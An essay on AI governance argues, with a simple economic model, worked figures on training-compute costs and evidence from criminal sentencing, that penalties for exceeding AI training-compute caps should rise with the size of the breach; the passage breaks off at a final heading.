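# Marginal deterrence and graduated penalties for breaches of AI training-compute caps

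## What a compute cap is and why penalties should rise with the breach

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer that trains past the limit commits a breach, regardless of what the finished model can do. So far, caps exist mainly in proposals, some of which are now full treaty texts. A cap also needs a penalty schedule, which assigns a penalty to each size of breach. The simplest schedule is a flat fine, which is the same for every breach. A graduated penalty rises with the size or seriousness of the breach. The argument for graduated penalties comes from writing on crime and punishment that is more than 250 years old, and it suits compute caps well because inspectors can count the computation used.

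### Counting the computation

A compute cap limits the total number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI model. Current models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through data. The usual unit for this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step. Chip makers quote operations per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example. One Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so a developer would need about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a week.

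There is less agreement on what counts as a training run. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, from the first large pass over general data (pre-training) to later fine-tuning. It also counts each operation at a standard numerical precision or as performed, whichever gives the higher total, so that a developer cannot lower its count by switching number formats. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep measuring. A project could therefore exceed a cap under the treaty's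 definition but not under Heim and Koessler's.

Most people who propose limits on computation would rather limit capability. Scher and colleagues write that they would have preferred this too, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the dangerous model already exists and may be impossible to contain. Computation is easier to govern in advance because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, and an outsider, such as the company that supplies the chips, can check it. Large amounts of computation are also expensive, so a high limit does not affect students and small firms.

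The link between computation and capability is real but loose. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regularities under which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training computation grows. Abilities follow less smoothly. When OpenAI developed its language model GPT-3, the smaller versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. (Some researchers put such jumps down to the way the tests award marks.)

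A bigger weakness is that better algorithms get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at two to six times a year, and the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from three to sixty. Even at the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves after two years what once took 9 × 10^24. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models every year, so someone has to keep lowering it.

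How fast a cap loosens may depend on how high it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scale. If that is right, small runs have gained less than the headline rates, and a low cap loosens more slowly than a high one.

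This weakness is one reason to consider limiting other quantities. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Such limits would take account of better algorithms as well as more computation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) rates the proposal as good but inferior to other ways of slowing development, in part because developers could game the measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of a company's computation that goes to capabilities research. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on the computation used to run models as well as to train them. Any of these limits would also need a penalty schedule.

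### Caps and trigger thresholds

Most training-compute thresholds in law today are trigger thresholds rather than caps. A developer may lawfully exceed one, but must then meet duties such as notifying the authority and doing required tests. It breaks the rule only by neglecting those duties. The European Union's AI Act has a trigger at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, had one at 10^26.

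Heim and Koessler favour using compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study. They consider it too crude to determine on its own which safety measures a model finally needs. This objection is stronger against a cap, which uses compute alone to decide whether a training run may happen at all. A cap would block some harmless runs and might allow some harmful ones. Scher and colleagues reply that closer study happens only after training, which they fear could be too late if nobody can recall the model. Someone who expects the first serious accident to be reversible therefore has little reason to prefer a cap to a compute threshold that triggers testing.

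The MIRI draft treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Anyone may train below 10^22 without asking. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23. The treaty's technical body could permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union could continue testing nuclear weapons underground up to 150 kilotons.

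The cap is low by industry standards. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and several well-known models of 2025 used more, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The overrun is the training computation that a developer uses beyond a cap. It is convenient to express it by giving the run's total size as a multiple of the cap, so a 2x run uses twice the cap. Under the MIRI draft, a new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would be a 4x run, one that just reached the European trigger would be 10x, and one at the old American trigger would be 100x.

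Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, so MIRI set the cap well below the 2025 frontier to leave a margin. A run at 1.1 times the cap uses up a little of that margin and a run at 100 times the cap uses up far more, so the larger breach is more likely to end in disaster. That is why it makes sense for penalties to rise with the size of the breach. If the cap were set at the very edge of catastrophe, the smallest breach would be about as bad as the largest, and there would be little reason to grade penalties.

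### Sheep, lambs and shillings

The English proverb "one might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb" describes what goes wrong when the penalty does not grow with the offence. World Wide Words' *Hanged for a Sheep as a Lamb* traces it to a collection of proverbs that John Ray published in 1678, and to a law that made sheep stealing a capital crime. A thief who would hang for taking a lamb faced no greater penalty for taking a full-grown sheep. Courts did apply the law, and Bodleian Libraries' *Executions in Oxford* (2016) lists three men hanged in Oxford on 27 March 1786 for stealing sheep.

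Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, argued in 1748 that legislators should keep penalties in proportion to crimes, because preventing a great crime matters more than preventing a small one. In China, he wrote, robbers who killed suffered a far worse death than other robbers, and robbers there did not kill. In Russia the penalty was the same either way, and robbers always killed. The "always" deserves little weight, since it comes from travellers' reports. But the mechanism is sound, because killing removes a witness and, under equal penalties, adds nothing to the robber's punishment.

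In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese jurist Beccaria stated the general point that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry equal punishment, nothing deters people from the greater one whenever it benefits them more. He imagined a scale of crimes with a matching scale of punishments, but doubted that anyone could calculate it exactly. He asked the legislator only to mark the main divisions and keep them in order, which is roughly what a penalty schedule with a few broad bands does.

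Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, found all this "more oracular than instructive" and set out to supply rules. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he gave the legislator four aims. The law should try to prevent every offence. If someone is going to offend anyway, it should lead them to choose the less harmful of two offences, and to do no more harm than their purpose requires. It should achieve all this with no more punishment than necessary. From these aims he derived several rules, including that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Where two offences compete, the punishment for the greater must be enough to make a person prefer the lesser. Each part of the harm should also carry some punishment, so that the offender has a motive to hold back at each step.

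That last rule fits a compute cap best, because a developer that has decided to exceed the cap still has to decide how much compute to use. Bentham illustrates the rule with theft in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If a thief who takes ten shillings is punished no more than one who takes five, the theft of the other five shillings goes unpunished. He also warns that a legislator who punishes small offences severely gives up the power to punish larger ones more.

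Critics told Bentham that offenders do not calculate. He replied that everyone calculates, some more exactly than others, and that people who are after money do so most. He offered no data, but a company that budgets a training run months ahead seems much more like his calculating offender than a burglar does.

The modern term "marginal deterrence" comes from *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), an essay that first appeared in 1970. Stigler argued against setting every punishment at the maximum, because offenders also decide how much to offend. Maximum punishments can look like a way to save money, since catching offenders is expensive and raising the punishment is often nearly free. But if the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. A law that executes people for both minor assault and murder provides no marginal deterrence to murder.

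### What the developer weighs

Bentham and Stigler both accounted for the chance that an offender escapes punishment. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the authority imposes it. In Stigler's example, a fine of $1,000 with one chance in ten of conviction has the same effect on the offender as a certain loss of $100. Bentham calculated the punishment needed to cancel a given profit. If the profit is £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, the punishment has to be £20. If the fine for breaching a compute cap were $200 million and the chance of having to pay it were one in four, the expected penalty would be $50 million.

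General deterrence discourages any breach of the cap. It works when a developer compares the expected penalty with everything it could gain from going over, and decides to stay under. Marginal deterrence discourages a larger breach in favour of a smaller one by giving the larger breach a higher expected penalty. A developer that has already decided to go over might, for example, stop at twice the cap because the extra penalty for a run at ten times the cap exceeds the extra gain.

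General and marginal deterrence conflict because every penalty has a ceiling, the most that the law allows or the offender can pay. A drafter who sets the fine for a 1.1x run at the ceiling gets the strongest general deterrence a fine can provide, but cannot fine a 100x run any more heavily. Drafters are strongly tempted to do this where people regard any breach as intolerable. One definition in the MIRI draft tends towards this approach by counting unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, however small the overrun. The draft's enforcement articles do, however, allow escalating responses.

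MIRI observes that a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, so the expected penalty may rise with the size of the overrun even when the fine does not. This effect is limited because the probability of detection cannot exceed one. If inspectors already catch half of the smallest overruns, then with the same fine, the expected penalty for the largest can be at most twice as high, while the gain from the larger run may grow by much more.

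Suppose the law caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP and sets a single maximum fine for exceeding the cap. One developer trains at 1.1 times the cap and another at 100 times, and inspectors are equally likely to catch either. Both face the same expected penalty, even though the second developer's overrun is 990 times the size of the first's.

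## Working out how far a developer will go under a flat fine

A developer facing a flat fine decides whether to exceed the cap and, if so, how much computation to use. The fine affects only whether it exceeds the cap. Economists worked this out for factories that break pollution limits, and the same reasoning applies to training runs.

### The choice as a formula

Let m be the size of a run as a multiple of the cap, so that m = 2 for a 2x run. V(m) is what the run is worth to the developer beyond the value of a run exactly at the cap, and C(m) is the cost of the extra computation. The authority detects a breach and collects the fine with probability p, and the fine is F. The developer's expected profit from the breach is

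profit(m) = V(m) − C(m) − p × F

A developer that stays at the cap makes zero by this measure, so it will exceed the cap if some size of run yields a gain net of computing cost, V(m) − C(m), that is larger than the expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) use the same rule in their basic model in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*.

To find out how far the developer goes, consider a run slightly larger than the one it has planned. The extra computation is worth buying as long as it adds more value than it costs. The developer stops at the size where the added value equals the added cost, which economists call the first-order condition:

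V′(m) = C′(m)

The prime mark stands for a rate of change, so V′(m) is the value added by a small increase in the size of the run. Neither p nor F appears in the condition, because the expected penalty is the same for every size of run. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, compares this with a business's fixed costs. A baker's rent affects whether to open the shop, but not how many loaves to bake once it is open.

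A developer would use the same condition to choose the size of its run if there were no cap. Under a flat fine, it therefore either complies in full or trains the model it would have trained without the law.

The more general result comes from Harford (1978), in *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes*. Harford studied a firm that maximises its expected profit under a pollution standard that the authorities cannot enforce perfectly. In this model, the size of the violation depends on the marginal expected penalty, which is the increase in the expected penalty for a slightly larger violation. Applied to a compute cap, with a fine F(m) that varies with the size of the run and a constant chance of detection, the developer stops where

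V′(m) − C′(m) = p × F′(m)

Under a flat fine, F′(m) is zero, so only value and computing cost remain in the equation. If the fine rises with m, the right-hand side is positive and the developer stops sooner. How much sooner depends on how steeply the fine rises around the stopping point, not on how large it is.

Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, also allows the chance of detection to rise with the size of the violation. Even a flat fine then restrains the firm to some extent. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models companies that copy a competitor's AI model by training on its outputs. It finds that, with suitable detection, a finite penalty can stop nearly all of the copying.

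Keeler (1990), in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement*, was uneasy about models with a fixed penalty because firms seldom disregard a pollution standard completely where a regulator makes any effort to enforce it. This is a fair concern for pollution control, where a large discharge is probably easier to notice than a small one. A flat fine with a constant chance of detection is therefore an extreme case, but working through it shows what happens when the expected penalty does not grow with the breach.

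### An example with assumed figures

Every figure in this example is an assumption. The cap is 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft and equal to the European Union's trigger threshold. Computation costs $10 million per 10^25 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in training computation is worth $1 billion to the developer. The authority detects and fines half of all overruns, whatever their size.

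Only the computing cost has much evidence behind it. The assumed rate matches MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP and the estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). It also looks about right at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the computing cost of current frontier runs at roughly $500 million. The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $500 million at the assumed rate.

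In millions of dollars, the assumptions give

V(m) = 1,000 × log10(m)

C(m) = 10 × (m − 1)

The logarithm is 0 at the cap and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. V′(m) is about 434/m, which falls as the run grows, while C′(m) is always 10. They are equal at m = 43.4, so the developer's best run is about 43 times the cap, or 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less compute than Grok 4's training used.

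The table shows the gain at five sizes and what remains of it after the expected penalty under three flat fines. All amounts are in millions of dollars and follow from the assumptions.

| Size of run | Extra value | Extra computing cost | Gain net of computing cost | Profit, $300m fine | Profit, $1bn fine | Profit, $2.5bn fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 41 | 1 | 40 | −110 | −460 | −1,210 |
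| 2x | 301 | 10 | 291 | 141 | −209 | −959 |
| 10x | 1,000 | 90 | 910 | 760 | 410 | −340 |
| 43x | 1,633 | 420 | 1,213 | 1,063 | 713 | −37 |
| 100x | 2,000 | 990 | 1,010 | 860 | 510 | −240 |

The developer's expected profit is highest at 43x under a flat fine of either $300 million or $1 billion. The larger fine lowers that profit by $350 million but does not reduce the size of the run.

The higher fine does deter small overruns. At $300 million, the developer would lose money on any run below about 1.4x, and at $1 billion, on any run below about 3.3x. The $1 billion fine would deter a second developer that values computation equally but has only enough chips for a 2x run, because its gain of $291 million is less than the expected penalty. It would not deter the developer that can reach 43x. A middling flat fine therefore prevents the mildest breaches but not the serious ones, which are the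 ones a compute cap is mainly meant to prevent.

A fine that rises even gently with the size of the breach limits overruns better than a flat fine. Suppose the fine increases by $20 million for each additional multiple of the cap. With a 50% chance of detection, each multiple adds $10 million to the expected penalty, the same as its computing cost, so the developer's expected cost of further computation doubles. Its best run falls from 43x to about 22x, which earns only about 7% less before penalties. The last part of a large overrun may be worth much less to the developer than the first, in which case a gently rising fine is enough to deter it.

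### How large a flat fine has to be

To deter this developer from any overrun, the expected penalty must exceed its peak gain of $1,213 million. At a 50% chance of detection, that requires a fine of about $2.43 billion. A fine above that level deters every overrun, from 1.1x to 100x and beyond. If the law allows such a fine, the developer can pay it and the assumptions are right, a drafter could set a single flat fine instead of graduated penalties.

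The deterrent fine in the example is a plausible sum for a leading company. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and the fine is about 25% of that.

Knowing whether the fine is large enough is harder. The authority has to base it on the developer with the most to gain, and developers have good reason to keep their estimates private. Suppose one developer values each tenfold increase in computation at $1.5 billion instead of the assumed $1 billion. Its best run is about 65x, and its gain is $2.079 billion. A fine of $2.43 billion still leaves it with an expected profit of more than $860 million, so it goes ahead at full size. When a flat fine is too low, the developers it fails to deter are those that value computation most, and they also choose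 the largest runs.

Authorities should expect to make some mistakes of this kind, and even accept them. Polinsky and Shavell argue that tolerating some under-deterrence is generally worthwhile because it saves on enforcement costs. Some developers will still breach the cap, and marginal deterrence is meant to limit how far they exceed it.

US pollution enforcement shows what can happen when fines fall behind the gain from a violation. Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* finds that breaking the rules is profitable in aggregate even after penalties, and that the largest violations are almost always profitable. One example is a copper smelter in Hayden, Arizona, whose owner, ASARCO, had been violating regulations since 2005. In a 2015 settlement, ASARCO agreed to spend an estimated $150 million on coming into compliance, pay a $4.5 million penalty and spend $9 million on local projects. If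 it could have made the $150 million investment in 2005, the delay was worth more than the penalty and local projects combined at any interest rate above about 1% a year. This doesn't prove that ASARCO made that calculation, but a company that did would have had little reason to comply sooner.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the developer's best run, along with the flat fine needed to deter every overrun.

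| Changed assumption | Best run | Flat fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43x | $2.43bn |
| Chance of detection is 25% | 43x | $4.85bn |
| Computation costs $50m per 10^25 FLOP | 8.7x | $1.11bn |
| Each tenfold increase is worth $100m | 4.3x | $61m |
| Each tenfold increase is worth $10bn | 434x | $44bn |
| Value follows the square root of computation, with the first tenfold increase still worth $1bn | 535x | $9.8bn |
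| The cap is 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 87x | $3.02bn |
| A $1bn contract goes to the largest model, and a rival's model is at 60x | just over 60x | $4.38bn |

Computing cost limits the size of a run independently of any fine. If computation were free, the developer in the example would always gain from a larger run, because the value keeps growing with size, however slowly. At five times the assumed price of computation, the best run is less than 9x even with no penalty.

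The cost of extra computation may restrain a developer more than the example allows. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the cost of small chip purchases as roughly proportional to the computation they provide. Large training runs also need cooling, power supplies, fast connections between chips and specialist staff. Globally, the cost per unit of computation rises with investment because the semiconductor supply chain takes time to adjust. This effect depends on total investment rather than one company's run, but a developer that suddenly wanted many more chips could face something similar. If a developer has to stop serving customers to free chips for an illegal run, C(m) should also include the lost income.

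However, a drafter who relies on computing cost to keep overruns small is relying on a restraint that weakens as hardware improves. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, use an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 37% a year. If everything else in the example stayed the same, the best run would grow from 43x to almost 60x within a year.

The $1 billion value of a tenfold increase is the least certain figure in the example. Nobody outside the companies knows the true value, and the companies may not know it either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes large investments in AI as a bet on uncertain returns, partly because many businesses are struggling to adopt the technology. In the table, when a tenfold increase is worth ten times as much, the best run is ten times as large and the deterrent fine is about 18 times as high.

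The shape of the value curve is also uncertain. A logarithm is a reasonable first guess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that one broad index of AI capability rises by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in computation. Other measures grow faster. For example, the length of task that a model can complete seems to follow a power law, under which each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the result. Which curve fits depends on what customers pay for, and Fogelson and colleagues call for more research on how revenue grows with investment in computation. The square-root row in the table is a simple power law that gives the first tenfold increase the same value as the main example does, but its best run is twelve times as large as the main example's.

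Hao and Merrill approach the same question from the firm's side, with a monopolist that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and how much output to sell. Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their needs. Hao and Merrill assume by default, with significant uncertainty, that the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of the model's quality. The price, like the value in the example, therefore rises by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase in training computation. But a better model also sells more, so the firm's profit before training costs grows faster than the price.

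Under the paper's logarithmic default, a profit-maximising firm would multiply its training computation by at most about 4.1 each year, whereas the actual trend is about five. That trend would make sense only if returns to quality diminished very little. Developers may be overspending, or they may expect more from large runs than the logarithm implies. Either way, they act as if V(m) were steeper than in the example, and whether a developer breaches the cap depends on its own estimate of V(m). The model leaves out competition and the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement, both of which could give a developer further reasons to train larger models.

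Better algorithms will force the authority to keep lowering the cap, but under a flat fine a lower cap does not restrain a developer that has decided to breach it. If the cap in the example falls by half, the developer's best run is still 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is now 87 times the cap. Complying now costs the developer more, so the fine needed to deter a breach rises from $2.43 billion to $3.02 billion. Harford found that the shape of the expected penalty determines whether a firm responds to a tighter standard by polluting less or more. If the fine rises at an increasing rate with the overrun, a lower cap puts the same run on a steeper part of the schedule and gives the developer a reason to shrink the run. An authority that lowers the cap therefore needs to review the penalty schedule at the same time.

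The formula also assumes a developer sees a 50% chance of paying $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $500 million. Harford defends this assumption for pollution fines, arguing that the risk is small or that investors can spread it over other holdings. That argument is less convincing for a company whose survival might depend on the outcome. Such a company might give up at a fine below $2.43 billion. The formula does not account for an authority that confiscates the model as well as fining the developer. A developer with a more valuable model would lose more, so confiscation would act like a graduated penalty even alongside a flat fine.

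Finally, returns may jump instead of diminishing smoothly. Fogelson and colleagues describe a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best, where a small increase in computation can move a developer from second place to first. Suppose the contract is worth $1 billion, the largest model wins it, and a rival already has a model trained with 60 times the cap. The developer in the example would then go just past 60x, because the contract is worth far more than the small loss from exceeding 43x. The flat fine still has no influence on the size of the run.

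A graduated penalty is also harder to set here. To make the developer prefer 43x to a winning run, the fine for just over 60x would have to be about $1.95 billion higher than the fine for 43x. A fine that rises gradually works well when returns diminish smoothly, but here it would leave the developer with the same reason to go for the contract. The schedule needs a large step below any size at which developers expect a jump in value, and the authority may not know what that size is. A developer that expects to win a decisive race may value the gain far above any fine.

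## Checking that offenders respond to the steps between penalties

A graduated penalty limits overruns only if developers respond to the difference between one penalty and the next. Bentham and Stigler assumed that offenders do, and the formula in the previous section depends on the same assumption. The evidence for it is limited. Most of it concerns people facing prison in the United States, and some of the best-known results have not held up well.

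### Sentences across American states

The most direct test, *Marginal deterrence at work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2019), uses data on prison sentences. It ranks the offences of 8,071 inmates from a 2004 survey of American prisons on the 43-level scale of the federal sentencing guidelines. Unarmed robbery is at level 21 and first-degree murder at level 43. The arrests go back to 1953, but most happened in the last few years before the survey. Average sentences at the top of the scale are 30 times as long as those at the bottom.

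That alone proves little, because a legislature that cared only about retribution would also punish murder more than trespass. Crinò and colleagues therefore test more specific predictions, from a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png. In this model, a government that wants to discourage a moderately serious crime must raise the penalty for that crime and for every worse one, or some offenders will commit a worse crime instead. The maximum penalty limits how far it can raise them, so a government with a higher maximum can punish the whole range more heavily.

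The model also predicts lower penalties where catching offenders is expensive. A government there catches fewer of them, so the expected penalty for the worst crime falls. The actual penalty for that crime is already at the maximum, so the government can keep a gap between the penalties for the worst crime and lesser crimes only by punishing the lesser crimes more lightly.

Crinò and colleagues measure the maximum penalty by whether a state had the death penalty at the time, and the cost of catching offenders by police wages. With the death penalty in force, sentences for the same type of crime are about 19% longer, or 2.4 years for the average inmate. Where police wages are about a fifth lower, sentences are 8% longer, or about one year. As the model predicts, penalties also rise more steeply in states that had the death penalty for longer than average. The worst offences there receive 32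 times the sentence of the mildest, compared with 25 times in the other states.

These results fit the theory, but they describe how legislators and judges set penalties, not how offenders respond to them. They are also only correlations. A state with harsh attitudes to crime might both keep the death penalty and give burglars long sentences. Comparisons within the same state over time give similar results, but few states changed their law in the period. For crimes committed for gain, which most resemble a breach by a company, the link with the death penalty is less than half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

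In the working-paper version of *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) examined how offenders respond by estimating how steeply sentences rise in each state and comparing that with the average severity of its inmates' crimes. Among the steeper half of states, a one-standard-deviation increase in steepness was associated with an 8.6% lower average offence level. They found no relationship among the flatter half.

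This is weak evidence at best, because each half contains only about 20 states and the data leave out inmates serving life or awaiting execution. A state with a steep penalty schedule probably gives more of its worst offenders those sentences. Those offenders would then be missing from the data, and the average crime would look milder even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The published version omits the test.

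### When three-strikes laws flattened the steps

Three-strikes laws are a clearer comparison because they removed steps between penalties. Twenty-four American states passed them between 1993 and 1995, imposing very long sentences on people with repeated serious convictions. Under California's 1994 law, a person with two strikes faced at least 25 years to life for any further felony, violent or not.

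Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, compared offenders arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999 who had committed the same crimes in a different order. On Iyengar's reading of California's three-strikes law, a burglary followed by a theft counted as two strikes, while a theft followed by a burglary counted as only one. Any change after 1994 in the gap between these offenders' behaviour would be the effect of the law.

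The results show both effects that theory predicts from a flat, heavy penalty. Offenders with two strikes became 28% less likely to commit another crime within two years, but those who did were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose a violent one. Robberies rose as a share of their crimes and burglaries fell. The two crimes have much the same aim, but robbery involves force.

On these estimates, the law still reduced violent crime overall. Iyengar calculates that it prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year by deterring people from offending at all, and that the shift towards violence added 21,000 violent crimes. A drafter could cite these figures for or against a heavy flat penalty. For a compute cap, the choice would depend on how much worse the largest overruns are than the smallest.

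Iyengar offers another explanation for the shift. The law may have deterred burglars and thieves while having little effect on violent offenders, so that violence made up a larger share of the remaining crime. Some details suggest that individuals did switch. For example, more rape charges came with a charge of burglary or theft. But the shift also appeared, at about 4 percentage points, among people with one strike, whose sentences the law doubled for every crime. Doubling all sentences widens the gap between them in years, which by the formula in the previous section should have made violence less attractive. Iyengar suggests that each additional year in prison bothers offenders less than the one before.

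In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2017) points out a more basic problem with the design. Only serious or violent felonies count as strikes in California, so a theft does not count, whether it comes before or after a burglary. The two groups in Iyengar's comparison therefore had the same number of strikes and faced the same sentences. The wording of the law supports Roodman. If he is right, neither the fall in offending nor the shift towards violence deserves much weight.

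*The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) examines the gap between the penalties for lesser crimes and for murder. A robber who already faces a life sentence has little more to lose by killing a witness, a point Montesquieu made about robbers in Russia. Using data from all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, Marvell and Moody compared homicide in states that passed these laws with homicide elsewhere. They estimate that the laws led to 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run.

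Only a few offenders would have to kill for this to happen. There were only about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so if one in a thousand of those other crimes turned into a murder, the number of murders would rise by about 17%.

The legal economist Steven Shavell had pointed out that this reasoning assumes the same chance of capture for both crimes. Police solved 66% of murders in 1997 but only 26% of reported robberies, so murder can carry a higher expected penalty even when the sentence is the same. Marvell and Moody accept that most robbers are better off not killing, but argue that a few will misjudge the odds or find that the witness is the main evidence against them.

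It is harder to explain why the increase appears in almost all of the 24 states when most of them sentenced very few people under their laws. Marvell and Moody found little evidence of a link between the details of each law and the size of the increase. If flatter penalties caused the increase in killings, the states that flattened them most should have had the largest increases.

Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002), in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, repeated the exercise with 188 cities. According to ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study*, they found that homicide increased by 13–14% in the short run and 16–24% in the long run. This is a useful check, but both studies cover the same laws in the same period, so anything else that set those states apart in the 1990s could have affected both. By contrast, Iyengar found that reoffenders in California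 moved away from murder, and attributes this to the death penalty, which remained a step above life imprisonment.

Other laws have added a step instead of removing one. Many states lengthened sentences for crimes committed with a gun, so an armed robber faces more time than an unarmed one. The economist David Abrams found that gun robberies fell by almost 18% within three years of such laws. Roodman rebuilt the data, adding more police agencies and handling missing figures differently, and most of the new estimates showed an increase in gun robberies.

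Roodman reproduced eight studies of prison and crime, found significant statistical problems in seven, and substantially reinterpreted four. The eight did not include the studies by Crinò and colleagues and by Marvell and Moody, but there is no reason to assume those are more reliable. The evidence from criminal sentencing is consistent with marginal deterrence but too weak to show a drafter how steep a penalty schedule should be.

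### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have a more general reason to doubt policies that rely on the size of penalties. In his 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of capture deters crime far more consistently than the severity of punishment. Lengthening already long sentences seems to add little deterrence, while policing that visibly raises the risk of arrest often reduces crime.

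Offenders can respond weakly to a much harsher penalty, as they did to California's third strike. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been charged with two but convicted of a lesser offence on one. The first group faced roughly four times as long in prison for a further felony, and police arrested them about 15% less often. Roodman reanalysed the data and found that the difference was largely confined to drug offences, with almost none for major violent and property crimes.

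How well a severe penalty deters also depends on how certain it is. Roodman describes drink-driving research by H. Laurence Ross, who found that accidents in Finland did not clearly fall after the government doubled the maximum prison sentence in 1950. Ross thought that the size of a penalty matters less when drivers are unlikely to face it, and that police and courts may resist applying penalties they consider extreme. The same could happen with a compute cap. If developers expect the authority to settle for far less than the fine in the schedule, the upper steps will not deter them.

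However, certainty and graduated penalties complement each other. In the formula, the chance of detection multiplies the rate at which the fine rises, so better detection makes a rising fine more effective at limiting the size of a run. The table uses the running example's assumptions to compare a flat fine of $1 billion with one that rises by $20 million for each additional multiple of the cap.

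| Chance of detection | Best run, flat fine | Best run, rising fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43x | 36x |
| 25% | 43x | 29x |
| 50% | 43x | 22x |
| 90% | 43x | 16x |

Even certain detection would not change the result under the flat fine, because the developer's gain of $1,213 million exceeds the fine. If an authority spends its budget on inspectors, as Nagin's findings would support, it gets more from that spending when the fine rises with the overrun.

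Nagin's conclusion still suggests a correction to the schedule. Suppose developers give increases in the fine only half the weight that the formula assumes. At a 50% chance of detection, their best run would then be 29x instead of 22x. The drafter would have to double the fine's rate of increase, to $40 million per multiple, to bring the best run back to 22x.

Companies may respond more to the severity of a penalty than prisoners do. The last years of a long sentence are far in the future, and many offenders do not know what sentence they face. A company has to pay a fine much sooner, and it loses the second billion dollars as surely as the first.

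Roodman also discusses a case in which offenders knew exactly what extra penalty they faced for reoffending. In 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also have to serve the remainder of the old sentence. Each additional month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. Prisoners with more time suspended had also served less of their sentence, which complicates the comparison, but Roodman's best guess is that deterrence explains much of the effect. A developer with a legal department and a published penalty schedule would similarly know the penalty for a breach in advance.

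### When a fine becomes a price

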